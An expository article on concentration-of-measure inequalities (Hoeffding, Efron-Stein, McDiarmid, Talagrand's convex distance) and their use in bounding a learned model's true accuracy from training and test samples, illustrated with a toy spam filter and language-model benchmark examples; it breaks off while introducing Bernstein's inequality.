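# Concentration of measure and estimates of a learned model's accuracy from finite samples

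## Accuracy, samples and the randomness between them

Concentration of measure is the principle in probability theory that a quantity depending on many independent random variables, but not too much on any one of them, almost always lies close to its average. The mathematician Michel Talagrand put it in roughly those words in 1996. In machine learning, it helps determine how far to trust an error rate measured on a limited number of examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, used it to work out when a learning algorithm's error on its training data must be close to its error on new data.

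A spam filter that sorts 900 of 1,000 messages correctly has an accuracy of 90% on those messages. On another 1,000 messages from the same mail server, the count might be 893 or 912. Even if the filter is right on exactly 90% of all the server's mail, two such batches will give the same count only about 3% of the time. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests, gives it as $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$ for a share $s$ of right answers out of $n$. For 90% of 1,000, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%.

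The 90% figure is exact for the first thousand messages and uncertain only as an estimate for the server's mail in general. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the questions actually in a test "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Confusing the two can make rankings misleading. *evalci* (2026), the paper behind a software library for comparing language model scores, found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on a public leaderboard were statistically insignificant.

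### The quantities, worked out for one filter

The **population** is all the messages the filter might receive, together with how often each kind occurs. Formally, it is a probability distribution $D$ over examples $z = (x, y)$, where $x$ is the input (a message) and $y$ is the correct output (spam or not). Suppose that 20% of the server's messages contain a link, and 70% of those are spam. Of the other 80%, 5% are spam.

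A **sample** is **i.i.d.** (independent and identically distributed) when every example in it comes from the same distribution $D$ and no example affects which others appear. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) calls this the theory's "only unverifiable assumption" and says the strength of every result depends on it. Langford gives the example of rain forecasting, where independence is a fair approximation only if the days are far apart.

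A **learning algorithm** $A$ takes a training sample $S = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$ and returns a function $A_S$, the **fitted model**. Suppose the spam algorithm is very crude and looks only at whether a message contains a link. It gives each message the more common label among training messages of the same kind, or "not spam" in a tie. Its training sample has $m = 20$ messages. Three contain a link, and two of those are spam. None of the other seventeen is spam. So the fitted model labels every message with a link as spam and all others as not spam.

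The **loss** $\ell(f, z)$ measures how wrong the model $f$ is on the example $z$, and $M$ is its largest possible value. For a model that predicts house prices, the loss might be the squared difference between the predicted and actual price. For a classifier, the natural choice is the **0-1 loss**, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is one minus the accuracy.

The **risk** is the expected loss of the fitted model on a new example:

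$$R(A_S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\ell(A_S, z)].$$

The filter misclassifies the 30% of messages with links that are harmless and the 5% of the others that are spam, so its risk is $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.10$. This calculation is possible only because the population is made up. For real mail, nobody knows $D$, so nobody can compute the risk, and the rest of the theory is about estimating it. The risk also depends on the sample. If one of the two spam messages with links had been a harmless message without a link, the sample would have contained one spam and one harmless message with links, the algorithm would have labeled every message "not spam", and the risk would have been $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.18$.

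The **training error** is the average loss on the examples that went into the fitting. Bousquet and Elisseeff call it the empirical error:

$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(A_S, z_i).$$

Here the filter misclassifies one of the 20 training messages, the harmless one with a link, so the training error is $1/20 = 0.05$, which is half the risk.

For the **leave-one-out error** one removes a training example, fits the model again on the remaining $m - 1$, scores the new model on the missing example, and repeats this for every example in turn. With $S^{\setminus i}$ for the sample without its $i$-th member,

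$$R_{\text{loo}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(A_{S^{\setminus i}}, z_i).$$

Removing either of the two spam messages with links leaves a tie, so the new model wrongly lets the removed message through. Removing the harmless message with a link leaves only the two spam messages with links, so the new model wrongly blocks the harmless one. The other seventeen messages are classified correctly when removed, so the leave-one-out error is $3/20 = 0.15$.

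Finally, a **test set** consists of $n$ examples $z'_1, \dots, z'_n$ that played no part in fitting or choosing the model $f$, and the **test-set error** is the average loss on them:

$$R_{\text{test}}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(f, z'_j).$$

With 100 mistakes on 1,000 fresh messages, as in the opening case, it is 0.10.

Bousquet and Elisseeff report the common view that the training error is far too optimistic and the leave-one-out error almost unbiased. Averaged over all possible samples, the leave-one-out error equals the risk of a model fitted to $m - 1$ examples. But an estimate that is right on average can still miss by half on a particular sample, as the 0.15 here does. With twenty examples, of which only three have links, the estimate averages over little data.

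Bousquet and Elisseeff use "generalization error" to mean the risk, but Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, use it to mean the risk minus the training error. We call this difference the **generalization gap**. For the filter, the gap is $0.10 - 0.05 = 0.05$.

### Where the randomness comes from

Bousquet and Elisseeff name two sources of randomness that affect a learning algorithm: the draw of the training set and noise in the measurements (errors in the recorded inputs or labels). They mainly study the draw, so they ask how the fitted function changes when the composition of the training set changes.

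Their results still hold for noisy data, because noise is part of $D$ and an i.i.d. sample from a noisy population is still an i.i.d. sample. But the risk then measures how often the model disagrees with the noisy labels, which can differ from its true error rate. Suppose that the person labelling the test messages hits the wrong key one time in twenty, at random. A filter with a true error rate of 10% will then look wrong on $0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.14$ of the messages. With a million test messages, the measured error rate would be very close to 14%.

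*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) relabelled the validation set of ImageNet, the standard test of image classifiers for over a decade, and concluded that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect. Under the new labels, the scores of conventionally trained classifiers rose by up to 1.2%, and those of multimodal language models by 5–6%. Part of the rise comes from more generous marking, since a model now gets credit for any of an image's valid labels. The set has 50,000 images, so the standard error of a score near 80% is under 0.2 points. The correction is several times larger than this and favours one kind of model over another, and testing on more images labelled the same way would not have fixed the original scores.

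For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked the questions, reference answers and grading in physics tests for language models. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from domain experts, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 that remained after the check. The standard error of the original score is at most about 3.5 points, so sampling cannot account for a rise of 31 points. The size of the rise should be discounted, because the physicists examined only questions on which every one of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts in a separate run had been marked wrong, and removing bad questions from that group can hardly lower the score. Still, it seems safe to say that the original score was badly off.

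The training algorithm can be random too. Bousquet and Elisseeff assume a deterministic algorithm, which always returns the same model for the same training set, whatever the order of the examples. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights, so the same data can yield different models. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the theory to such cases. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. Miller splits the variance of a test score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the randomness of the answers contributes two thirds of the variance when the model answers each question once. Asking each question many times removes that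 part but not the variance from the choice of questions.

### Reading "with probability at least 1 − δ"

In theorems about samples, an inequality between, say, the risk and the training error holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random draw of the sample. The user picks the **failure probability** $\delta$ in advance and often sets it to 0.05.

If a thousand laboratories each draw their own sample from the same population and compute their own bound with $\delta = 0.05$, on average at least 950 of them will get a true inequality. The others will get a false one because their samples happened to be unrepresentative, and their data may not reveal this. Once a laboratory has its sample, its inequality is either true or false. The 95% describes how often the procedure succeeds, not the probability that this filter, with this score, has a risk below the bound. That probability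 would require a prior assumption about which filters are likely to be good, and the theorem makes none.

Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi point out in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* that, for each fixed function, the inequality holds on a set of samples with probability at least $1 - \delta$, but this set may differ from one function to another. For the one sample a researcher has, the inequality will therefore hold for some functions and fail for others. If the researcher or an algorithm chooses a function after looking at the sample, the 95% probability no longer applies, because the search may have selected a function for which the inequality fails on that sample.

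### Two questions that look like one

A score of 90% on 1,000 examples can therefore raise either of two questions, depending only on what the examples were used for.

Suppose the filter existed before anybody collected the 1,000 messages. Its risk is then a fixed number, and the 1,000 losses are independent of one another. Finding how far their average can lie from the risk is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin from 1,000 tosses, however the filter was built. Langford calls results of this type test bounds and traces the method to work on the binomial distribution from 1934.

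Now suppose the algorithm learned from those 1,000 messages. Replacing one message may change the filter, and with it the losses on the other 999 messages and the risk. The losses are therefore no longer independent. For an arbitrary algorithm, the training error can be as far as possible from the risk of the fitted model. Bousquet and colleagues point out that one can always build a function that gives the right label on every training example and the wrong label everywhere else. When the inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input ever comes up twice, this function has a training error of 0 and a risk of 1, however large the sample is.

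Any theorem about the training error therefore has to assume something about the learning algorithm. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) assume uniform stability, which means that removing one training example never changes the loss at any point by more than a small amount. For algorithms that meet this condition, they bound the difference between the risk and the training error, and between the risk and the leave-one-out error, which also reuses the training examples. Their main theorem is not needed to justify trusting a held-out test score, because a simpler result is enough.

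Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, acknowledge that a test set gives a very good estimate of the risk and that people use one in practice. They study the harder question of what can be learned from the training sample with little or no extra data, which they consider essential to understanding the statistical properties of a learning algorithm.

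From here on, $m$ is the number of training examples and $n$ is the number of test examples, although Langford writes $m$ for the size of a test set and most recent papers on stability write $n$ for the size of a training set. The letter $\beta$ is the most that the loss at any point can change when one training example is removed, and $\gamma$ is the most it can change when one is replaced by another. Bousquet and Elisseeff work with $\beta$, while the 2019 and 2026 papers start from $\gamma$. Replacing an example amounts to removing it and then adding another, so $\gamma$ is at most $2\beta$.

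## Talagrand's principle and the inequalities that make it exact

Concentration of measure began in geometry. In 1951 Paul Lévy published a theorem about high-dimensional spheres, which Erhard Schmidt had proved independently three years earlier. It implies that if a region covers at least half the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, at most a share $e^{-(d-1)t^2/2}$ of the surface lies farther than $t$ from the region (Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart, 2012, *Concentration inequalities*). In three dimensions, the points within 0.1 of the equator make up 10% of the surface, but in 1,000 dimensions they make up more than 98%.

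The theorem carries over from regions to functions. Let $f$ be a function on the sphere whose values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points (a Lipschitz condition). The points where $f$ is at or below its median cover at least half the sphere, and at any point within $t$ of them, $f$ is at most the median plus $t$. So $f$ can exceed its median by more than $t$ only on the small part of the sphere that is farther than $t$ from those points. The same reasoning applied to $-f$ shows that $f$ can fall more than $t$ below its median only on a similarly small part.

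In the 1970s Vitali Milman used Lévy's theorem in a new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem about nearly round slices of high-dimensional convex bodies. He saw that the underlying idea was not limited to the sphere, and later described it as extending the law of large numbers from sums to all Lipschitz functions, without requiring independence.

Michel Talagrand's *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* (1994, printed in 1995) studies functions of many independent random variables of any kind, with applications ranging from packing problems to random graphs. His *A new look at independence* (1996) sets out the basic ideas in the simplest possible terms, and Bousquet and Elisseeff cite it for the principle. According to Guédon and Prochno (2024), in *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024*, concentration of measure is one of three areas that the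 Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters singled out when it gave Talagrand the prize.

### The principle, clause by clause

Bousquet and Elisseeff quote Talagrand's principle that a random variable that depends in a "smooth way" on many independent variables, "but not too much on any of them", is "essentially constant". The number of heads in 1,000 fair coin flips meets all of these conditions, but small changes to the setup can violate each one separately.

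If you flip a fair coin once and record the result 1,000 times, the total is still a sum of 1,000 terms, none larger than 1, but the terms are not independent. The total is 0 or 1,000 with equal probability, never near its expected value of 500. Copying each result fewer times has a smaller effect. If you flip the coin 100 times and record each result ten times, the total has a standard deviation of 50, compared with 15.8 for 1,000 independent flips. The 1,000 entries give no more information about the coin than the 100 flips do.

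If we flip 1,000 fair coins independently and score 1 for an odd number of heads and 0 for an even number, no single flip reveals the score. Someone who has seen 999 of the flips still has only a 50% chance of guessing it. But the score is not a smooth function of the flips, because turning over any one coin changes it from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The score is therefore as random as a single fair coin flip, whether there are ten coins or a million.

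If one coin in the head count is worth 1,000 instead of 1, the total lands near 500 or near 1,500, depending on that coin, and practically never near its expected value, 999.5. The other 999 coins still average out, but their scatter is too small to matter next to the effect of that one coin.

"Essentially constant" means that the spread is small relative to the number of variables. The number of heads in 1,000 flips commonly differs from 500 by 15 or 20, but this spread grows only as the square root of the number of flips. The standard deviation of the share of heads is therefore 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 flips and 0.05 points for a million.

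Bousquet and Elisseeff take the phrase to mean that the variable is, with high probability, close to its expected value. That expected value may differ from the quantity one wants to measure. With the mislabelled test messages, for instance, the measured error rate settles near 14%, although the true rate is 10%. For the same reason, showing that a model's training error is close to its risk requires showing both that the difference between them is nearly constant and that the constant is near zero. For stable algorithms, Bousquet and Elisseeff derive both from the same condition.

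### Hoeffding's inequality for sums

The letter $N$ will stand for the number of independent variables, since $m$ and $n$ already have their own meanings. For sums, the exact form of the principle is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let $X_1, \dots, X_N$ be independent, let $X_i$ always lie between $a_i$ and $b_i$, and let $S$ be their sum. Then for every $t > 0$

$$P\big(S - \mathbb{E}[S] \ge t\big) \le \exp\left(\frac{-2t^2}{\sum_i (b_i - a_i)^2}\right),$$

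and the probability that $S$ falls short of its expected value by $t$ or more obeys the same bound.

The proof in Lugosi (2004), in *Concentration-of-measure inequalities*, a set of lecture notes, starts from Markov's inequality: a nonnegative variable reaches a level $v$ with probability at most its expectation divided by $v$. Put $e^{s(S - \mathbb{E}[S])}$ into this, for some $s > 0$ that remains to be chosen, and the result is

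$$P\big(S - \mathbb{E}[S] \ge t\big) \le e^{-st}\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(S - \mathbb{E}[S])}\big].$$

The exponential turns the sum into a product. Because the $X_i$ are independent, the expectation of this product equals the product of $N$ separate expectations. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each of them by $e^{s^2(b_i - a_i)^2/8}$. The whole bound is then $e^{-st + s^2 \sum_i (b_i - a_i)^2/8}$, which is smallest at $s = 4t/\sum_i (b_i - a_i)^2$, where it equals Hoeffding's expression.

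Let $Y$ be a variable with mean zero that lies between $a$ and $b$. On this interval the curve $e^{sy}$ lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so the expectation of $e^{sY}$ is at most the expectation of the line. With $u = s(b-a)$ and $p = -a/(b-a)$, the expectation of the line equals $e^{\varphi(u)}$, where $\varphi(u) = -pu + \ln(1 - p + pe^u)$. Both $\varphi$ and its slope are zero at $u = 0$, and its second derivative has the form $q(1-q)$ for some $q$ between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds $1/4$. Hence $\varphi(u) \le u^2/8$, and the expectation of $e^{sY}$ is at most $e^{s^2(b-a)^2/8}$, which proves the lemma. The $1/4$ is the variance of a variable that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Hoeffding's inequality in effect gives every variable the variance it would have if it took only its two extreme values, with equal probability, so it can be very loose for variables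 that rarely change value.

Coin flips suit Hoeffding's inequality best. For 1,000 fair flips, the sum of squared ranges in the denominator is 1,000, so the probability of at least 550 heads is at most $e^{-2 \cdot 50^2/1000} = e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$. The exact probability is 0.00087. The table adds two other thresholds and a cruder bound, which Lugosi calls the Chebyshev-Cantelli inequality. It uses only the variance of the total, here 250, and bounds the probability of exceeding the mean by at least $t$ by $250/(250 + t^2)$.

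| Heads in 1,000 fair flips | Exact probability | Hoeffding's bound | Bound from the variance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 530 | 0.031 | 0.165 | 0.217 |
| at least 550 | 0.00087 | 0.0067 | 0.091 |
| at least 600 | 0.00000000014 | 0.0000000021 | 0.024 |

Hoeffding's bound is too high by factors of about 5, 8 and 15 in the three rows. These errors have little effect on the threshold, because the probabilities fall so steeply. Raising the threshold from 550 heads to 560 brings Hoeffding's bound down to 0.00087, the true probability of at least 550 heads. The bound from the variance is much too high far from the centre. It allows at least 600 heads about once in 41 attempts, when the true figure is about once in seven billion.

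Quanta Magazine (2024) used the same coin-flipping game to explain Talagrand's prize, and reported that 1,000 flips give between 450 and 550 heads 99.7% of the time. The exact figure is slightly higher, 99.86%, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees at least 98.9%. The inequality holds for every sample size but is not much use for very small ones. With ten flips, four to six heads come up 66% of the time, and the inequality guarantees only at least 10%.

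### The Efron-Stein inequality for the variance

Most quantities of interest in machine learning, the training error among them, are not sums of independent terms. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, and for other functions there is no such formula. There is, however, an inequality that can stand in for it. Let $F$ be any function of $N$ independent variables, and let $F^{(i)}$ be its value after a fresh, independent draw has replaced the $i$-th variable. Then

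$$\mathrm{Var}(F) \le \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\big(F - F^{(i)}\big)^2\right].$$

Bradley Efron and Charles Stein proved this in 1981 for functions whose value does not depend on the order of their inputs, and Michael Steele removed that restriction in 1986. Bousquet and Elisseeff cite Steele's form.

The inequality is exact for the number of heads. A fresh flip differs from the old one half the time, so each of the 1,000 expectations is $1/2$, and half their sum is 250, which equals the variance. Equality holds for every sum of independent variables, and Lugosi concludes from this that sums are, in a sense, the least concentrated functions. For the odd-or-even score, each expectation is again $1/2$ and the bound is again 250, although the score's variance is at most $1/4$. The bound is still true but useless, as expected for a function that is not smooth.

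One of Lugosi's examples bounds the spread of a quantity whose expected value is known only roughly. The quantity is the length of the longest sequence of heads and tails that appears in order, possibly with gaps, in both of two strings of a million coin flips. Changing any one of the two million flips changes this length by at most one, so its variance is at most a million and its standard deviation at most 1,000. Yet by Lugosi's account, mathematicians in 2004 could only place the length, as a fraction of the string, between 0.758 and 0.838 in the limit of long strings. Two people with different pairs of strings would typically get lengths within a thousand or two of each other, but nobody could have predicted whether those lengths would be nearer 760,000 or 830,000.

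A bound on the variance gives only weak bounds on the probabilities of rare events, as the last column of the table showed. Proving that these probabilities shrink exponentially requires a stronger assumption.

### McDiarmid's inequality, and why it is true

The assumption is that every variable has a limited effect in all circumstances. A function $F$ has **bounded differences** $c_1, \dots, c_N$ if replacing the $i$-th variable by any other possible value, with all the others held fixed, never changes $F$ by more than $c_i$. Colin McDiarmid showed in 1989 that if the variables are also independent, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$

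$$P\big(F - \mathbb{E}[F] \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \exp\left(\frac{-2\varepsilon^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\right).$$

When $F$ is a sum, $c_i = b_i - a_i$ and this is Hoeffding's inequality. But $F$ can be any function with bounded differences $c_i$, including the output of a long computation that nobody could write as a formula.

The proof follows a forecast of $F$ as the variables become known one after another. Before anything is known, the best forecast is $\mathbb{E}[F]$. After the first variable it is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid X_1]$, after the second $\mathbb{E}[F \mid X_1, X_2]$, and after the last one it is $F$ itself. Call the change in the forecast at step $i$

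$$V_i = \mathbb{E}[F \mid X_1, \dots, X_i] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid X_1, \dots, X_{i-1}].$$

The changes in the forecast add up to $F - \mathbb{E}[F]$. In the coin game, the forecast starts at 500, rises by 0.5 for each head, falls by 0.5 for each tail, and ends at the actual number of heads.

Each change has mean zero, given everything known before it, because a forecast expected to rise would already be too low. Each change also has a limited range. Once the first $i-1$ variables are known, the forecast given a value $x$ for the next one is an average of $F$ over the possible values of the later variables. Because the variables are independent, the forecast given another value $x'$ averages over the same possibilities with the same probabilities. The two averages can therefore be compared term by term, and each term differs by at most $c_i$, so $V_i$ lies in an interval of length at most $c_i$.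 Without independence, changing $X_i$ could change all the later variables too, and the difference could be far larger than $c_i$.

The rest is Hoeffding's argument with one adjustment. The $V_i$ are not independent, so the expectation of the product does not split into factors at once, but it can be peeled from the end. Given all the earlier variables, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expectation of $e^{sV_N}$ by $e^{s^2c_N^2/8}$, a plain number that one can take outside the remaining expectation. Then the same step removes $V_{N-1}$, and so on down to $V_1$, which leaves

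$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(F - \mathbb{E}[F])}\big] \le e^{s^2 \sum_i c_i^2/8}.$$

Markov's inequality with $s = 4\varepsilon/\sum_i c_i^2$ finishes the proof. Applying the result to $-F$ gives the same bound for downward deviations, so the two-sided bound has an extra factor of 2.

A sequence of forecast changes with mean zero is called a martingale difference sequence, and the technique is known as the martingale method. It was available long before anybody made full use of it. Boucheron and colleagues point out that Hoeffding noted in his 1963 paper that his inequality holds for martingales, and that Kazuoki Azuma stated this more explicitly in 1967. The same decomposition also proves the Efron-Stein inequality, because the changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add.

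McDiarmid's inequality quantifies the conditions in Talagrand's principle, and it gives only weak bounds for three scores that do not concentrate. For the odd-or-even score, every $c_i$ is 1, the whole range of the score, and the bound on the probability of exceeding the mean by $1/2$ is $e^{-1/2000} \approx 0.9995$. With the heavy coin, the sum of squares is just over a million, nearly all of it from that one coin, and the bound on the probability of exceeding the mean by 500 is 0.61. Copies of a single flip amount to one variable with $c_1 = 1000$, so the bound for a deviation of 500 is again 0.61, while the true probability is 0.5.

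If $F$ is an average of $N$ terms, each of which depends only on its own variable and can vary by at most $c$, then $c_i = c/N$ and the bound becomes $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2/c^2}$. The error of a fixed model on a test set is such an average. For the training error, Bousquet and Elisseeff need their stability condition to show that the $c_i$ are small.

An estimate with bounded differences can still be inaccurate. Replacing one of $N$ observations changes the observed frequency of any event by at most $1/N$. It therefore changes the largest gap between observed frequency and true probability, over a collection of events, by at most $1/N$, and Lugosi notes that this holds for any collection. If the observations vary continuously and the collection includes every finite set of values, one of these sets consists of exactly the values in the sample. Its observed frequency is 1 and its true probability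 is 0, so the largest gap is 1 for every sample. A function that memorizes its training examples and gets everything else wrong has the same gap between its accuracy on the sample and its true accuracy.

### What Talagrand's convex distance adds

The weakness of McDiarmid's inequality is that the numbers $c_i$ are fixed in advance and must cover the worst case. If changing the $i$-th value makes a large difference for even one list of values, however unlikely, then $c_i$ must be large.

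The longest increasing subsequence is a standard example. It is the longest increasing list that can be left after crossing out numbers from a given list, without reordering the rest. For 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, it has three numbers, such as 3, 4, 5. For $N$ independent random numbers between 0 and 1, its typical length is about $2\sqrt{N}$, or about 2,000 for a million numbers. Changing one number changes the length by at most one, so every $c_i$ is 1. McDiarmid's inequality then puts the length within about 1,360 of its expected value with probability at least 95%, which is a loose bound for a length of about 2,000.

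But in any particular list, most of the numbers hardly matter. If the longest increasing subsequence has length 2,000, changing the other 998,000 numbers cannot make the maximum length smaller. McDiarmid's inequality cannot use this, because the 2,000 positions differ from list to list and any position may be among them. In Talagrand's inequality, the weights on the positions can depend on the list.

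Let $A$ be a set of lists of length $N$, and choose nonnegative weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ whose squares add up to at most 1. The weighted distance $d_w(x, A)$ from a list $x$ to $A$ is the smallest total weight of the positions that one has to change to turn $x$ into a member of $A$. For any single choice of weights made in advance, Talagrand shows that

$$P(A) \cdot P\big(d_w(X, A) \ge t\big) \le e^{-t^2},$$

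which the martingale method can deliver too. The convex distance $D(x, A)$ is the largest value of $d_w(x, A)$ over all allowed weights, so the weights are now the worst possible ones for that particular $x$. Pollard (2005), in *A Note on Talagrand's Convex Hull Concentration Inequality*, writes Talagrand's result in the form

$$P(A) \cdot P\big(D(X, A) \ge t\big) \le e^{-t^2/4}.$$

If a set has probability at least one half, nearly every random list is close to it for all weights simultaneously. Covering infinitely many choices of weights weakens the bound by only a factor of 4 in the exponent.

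Applied to increasing subsequences, it works like this. Write $L(x)$ for the length of the longest one in the list $x$, let $q$ be the median of $L$, and let $A$ be the set of lists with $L \le q$, which has probability at least one half. For a given $x$, put equal weights $1/\sqrt{L(x)}$ on the positions of one longest increasing subsequence and zero on all the others. The squares add up to 1, so some list $y$ in $A$ differs from $x$ in at most $D(x, A)\sqrt{L(x)}$ of these positions. In the rest of them $y$ contains the same numbers as $x$, and they are still increasing, so

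$$q \ge L(y) \ge L(x) - D(x, A)\sqrt{L(x)}.$$

If $L(x)$ is at least $q + u$, it follows that $D(x, A)$ is at least $u/\sqrt{q+u}$, and the convex-distance inequality gives

$$P(L \ge q + u) \le 2\exp\left(\frac{-u^2}{4(q+u)}\right).$$

A similar argument gives $P(L \le q - u) \le 2\exp(-u^2/4q)$. The typical deviation is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{q}$. Since $q$ is of order $\sqrt{N}$, this bound is of order $N^{1/4}$, whereas McDiarmid's inequality gives $N^{1/2}$. For a million numbers, the length lies between about 1,810 and 2,200 with probability at least 95%, a range about seven times narrower than McDiarmid's. Baik, Deift and Johansson proved in 1999 that the true fluctuations are smaller still, of order $N^{1/6}$, which is around 10 for a million numbers.

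The proof goes by induction on the number of variables, and it is surprisingly short. For each $y$ in $A$, write down a row of zeros and ones with a 1 wherever $y$ differs from $x$. Then $D(x, A)$ equals the distance from the origin to the nearest weighted average of these rows, which is where the word "convex" comes from. Now suppose that the result holds for $N$ variables, and add one more with value $\omega$. Let $A(\omega)$ be the set of lists of length $N$ that $\omega$ completes to a member of $A$, and let $B$ be the set of those that at least one value completes. There are two ways from $(x, \omega)$ into $A$: keep $\omega$ and move $x$ into $A(\omega)$, or move $x$ only into $B$ and change $\omega$ as well. Because averages of rows are allowed, one can mix the two in any proportion $\lambda$ to $1 - \lambda$, and

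$$D^2\big((x,\omega), A\big) \le \lambda D^2\big(x, A(\omega)\big) + (1-\lambda) D^2(x, B) + (1-\lambda)^2.$$

Put both sides into $e^{(\cdot)/4}$ and average over $x$. Hölder's inequality and the induction hypothesis bound the result by

$$\frac{1}{P(B)}\, r^{-\lambda} e^{(1-\lambda)^2/4}, \qquad r = \frac{P(A(\omega))}{P(B)}.$$

A suitable choice of $\lambda$ reduces this to at most $(2-r)/P(B)$. Averaging over $\omega$ replaces $r$ by $\rho = P(A)/P(B)$, and since $\rho(2-\rho)$ is at most 1, the average of $e^{D^2/4}$ is at most $1/P(A)$. Markov's inequality then gives $P(D \ge t) \le e^{-t^2/4}/P(A)$. The choice of $\lambda$ relies on a small calculus lemma, which Pollard found slightly mysterious and replaced in a note with an application of Jensen's inequality.

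Talagrand first noticed how useful concentration of measure was outside pure mathematics when thinking about bin packing while proctoring a calculus exam. The problem is to fit $N$ items of random sizes into as few bins of size 1 as possible. Adding or changing one item changes the number of bins by at most one, so McDiarmid's inequality for a deviation of $t$ bins has $2t^2/N$ in the exponent, regardless of the items' sizes. With the convex distance, Talagrand gets an exponent of $t^2/(16N\,\mathbb{E}[X^2])$, where $X$ is the size of an item, for deviations that are not too large. If sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, this exponent is about nine times McDiarmid's. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is about ten times smaller, and McDiarmid's inequality gives the stronger bound.

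In the 1994 paper, Talagrand doubted that the martingale method could prove the convex-distance inequality. Other methods have since proved it, and Boucheron and colleagues give a proof based on transporting one probability distribution into another. Bousquet and Elisseeff do not need the convex-distance inequality for the stability theorem, because McDiarmid's inequality is enough.

Talagrand also proved an inequality for suprema of averages, meaning the largest of many averages computed from the same data. Boucheron and colleagues write that they never got beyond reading the proof line by line. In 2002 Bousquet published a version with good constants, which learning theorists often call Bousquet's inequality. It is separate from the stability theorem that Bousquet and Elisseeff published the same year.

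## A fixed model scored on a fresh test set

If the spam filter existed before anybody collected the test messages, its test-set error is an average of $n$ independent 0-1 losses, and replacing one message moves it by at most $1/n$. With every $c_i$ equal to $1/n$, the two-sided form of McDiarmid's inequality for a fixed model $f$ with risk $R(f)$ is

$$P\big(|R_{\text{test}}(f) - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

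This is Hoeffding's inequality for an average, and it is the simplest case of Talagrand's principle in machine learning.

The principle requires the measured accuracy to depend smoothly on the test messages, though the filter itself can be arbitrarily erratic. A filter that blocks every message with an odd number of letters reverses its decision when one letter is added, and its accuracy will be poor. But 1,000 test messages measure that accuracy as reliably as they would measure a good filter's, because replacing one message still changes only one loss. The same is true of a neural network with a trillion parameters, since neither the size of the model nor the way it was trained appears in the inequality. The model only has to stay the same whichever test messages are drawn, a condition that a model scored on its own training data does not meet.

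### How wide the margin is

Setting the right-hand side equal to the failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which *Concentration of Measure*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, applies to a classifier's error rate in this form. For $\delta = 0.05$ it is $1.358/\sqrt{n}$. If the loss can be as large as $M$, the margin is $M$ times as wide.

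Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, and a margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400 at a failure probability of one in twenty. The margin depends much less on the failure probability. With 1,000 examples, lowering that probability from one in twenty to one in a million only widens the margin from 4.3 points to 8.5.

The second column of the table gives the Hoeffding margin, which is the same for every score. The other columns give 95% intervals from four methods for a model that gets 90% of the test examples right.

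| Test examples | Hoeffding margin | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 76.4–100% | 75.9–97.1% | 82.4–95.1% | 82.6–94.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 85.7–94.3% | 86.9–92.5% | 88.0–91.8% | 88.0–91.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 88.6–91.4% | 89.1–90.8% | 89.4–90.6% | 89.4–90.6% |

Hoeffding's intervals are roughly twice as wide as those in the last two columns because the inequality allows for the largest variance a loss can have. For the 0-1 loss, that is 0.25, at an accuracy of 50%. The variance falls to 0.09 at 90% accuracy and about 0.01 at 99%, because nearly all the losses are 0. The standard error of a score on 1,000 examples is therefore 1.6 points at 50% accuracy, 0.95 at 90% and 0.3 at 99%.

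Bernstein's inequality takes the variance $\sigma^2$ of a single loss into account. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|R_{\text{test}}(f) - R(f)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{3n}.$$

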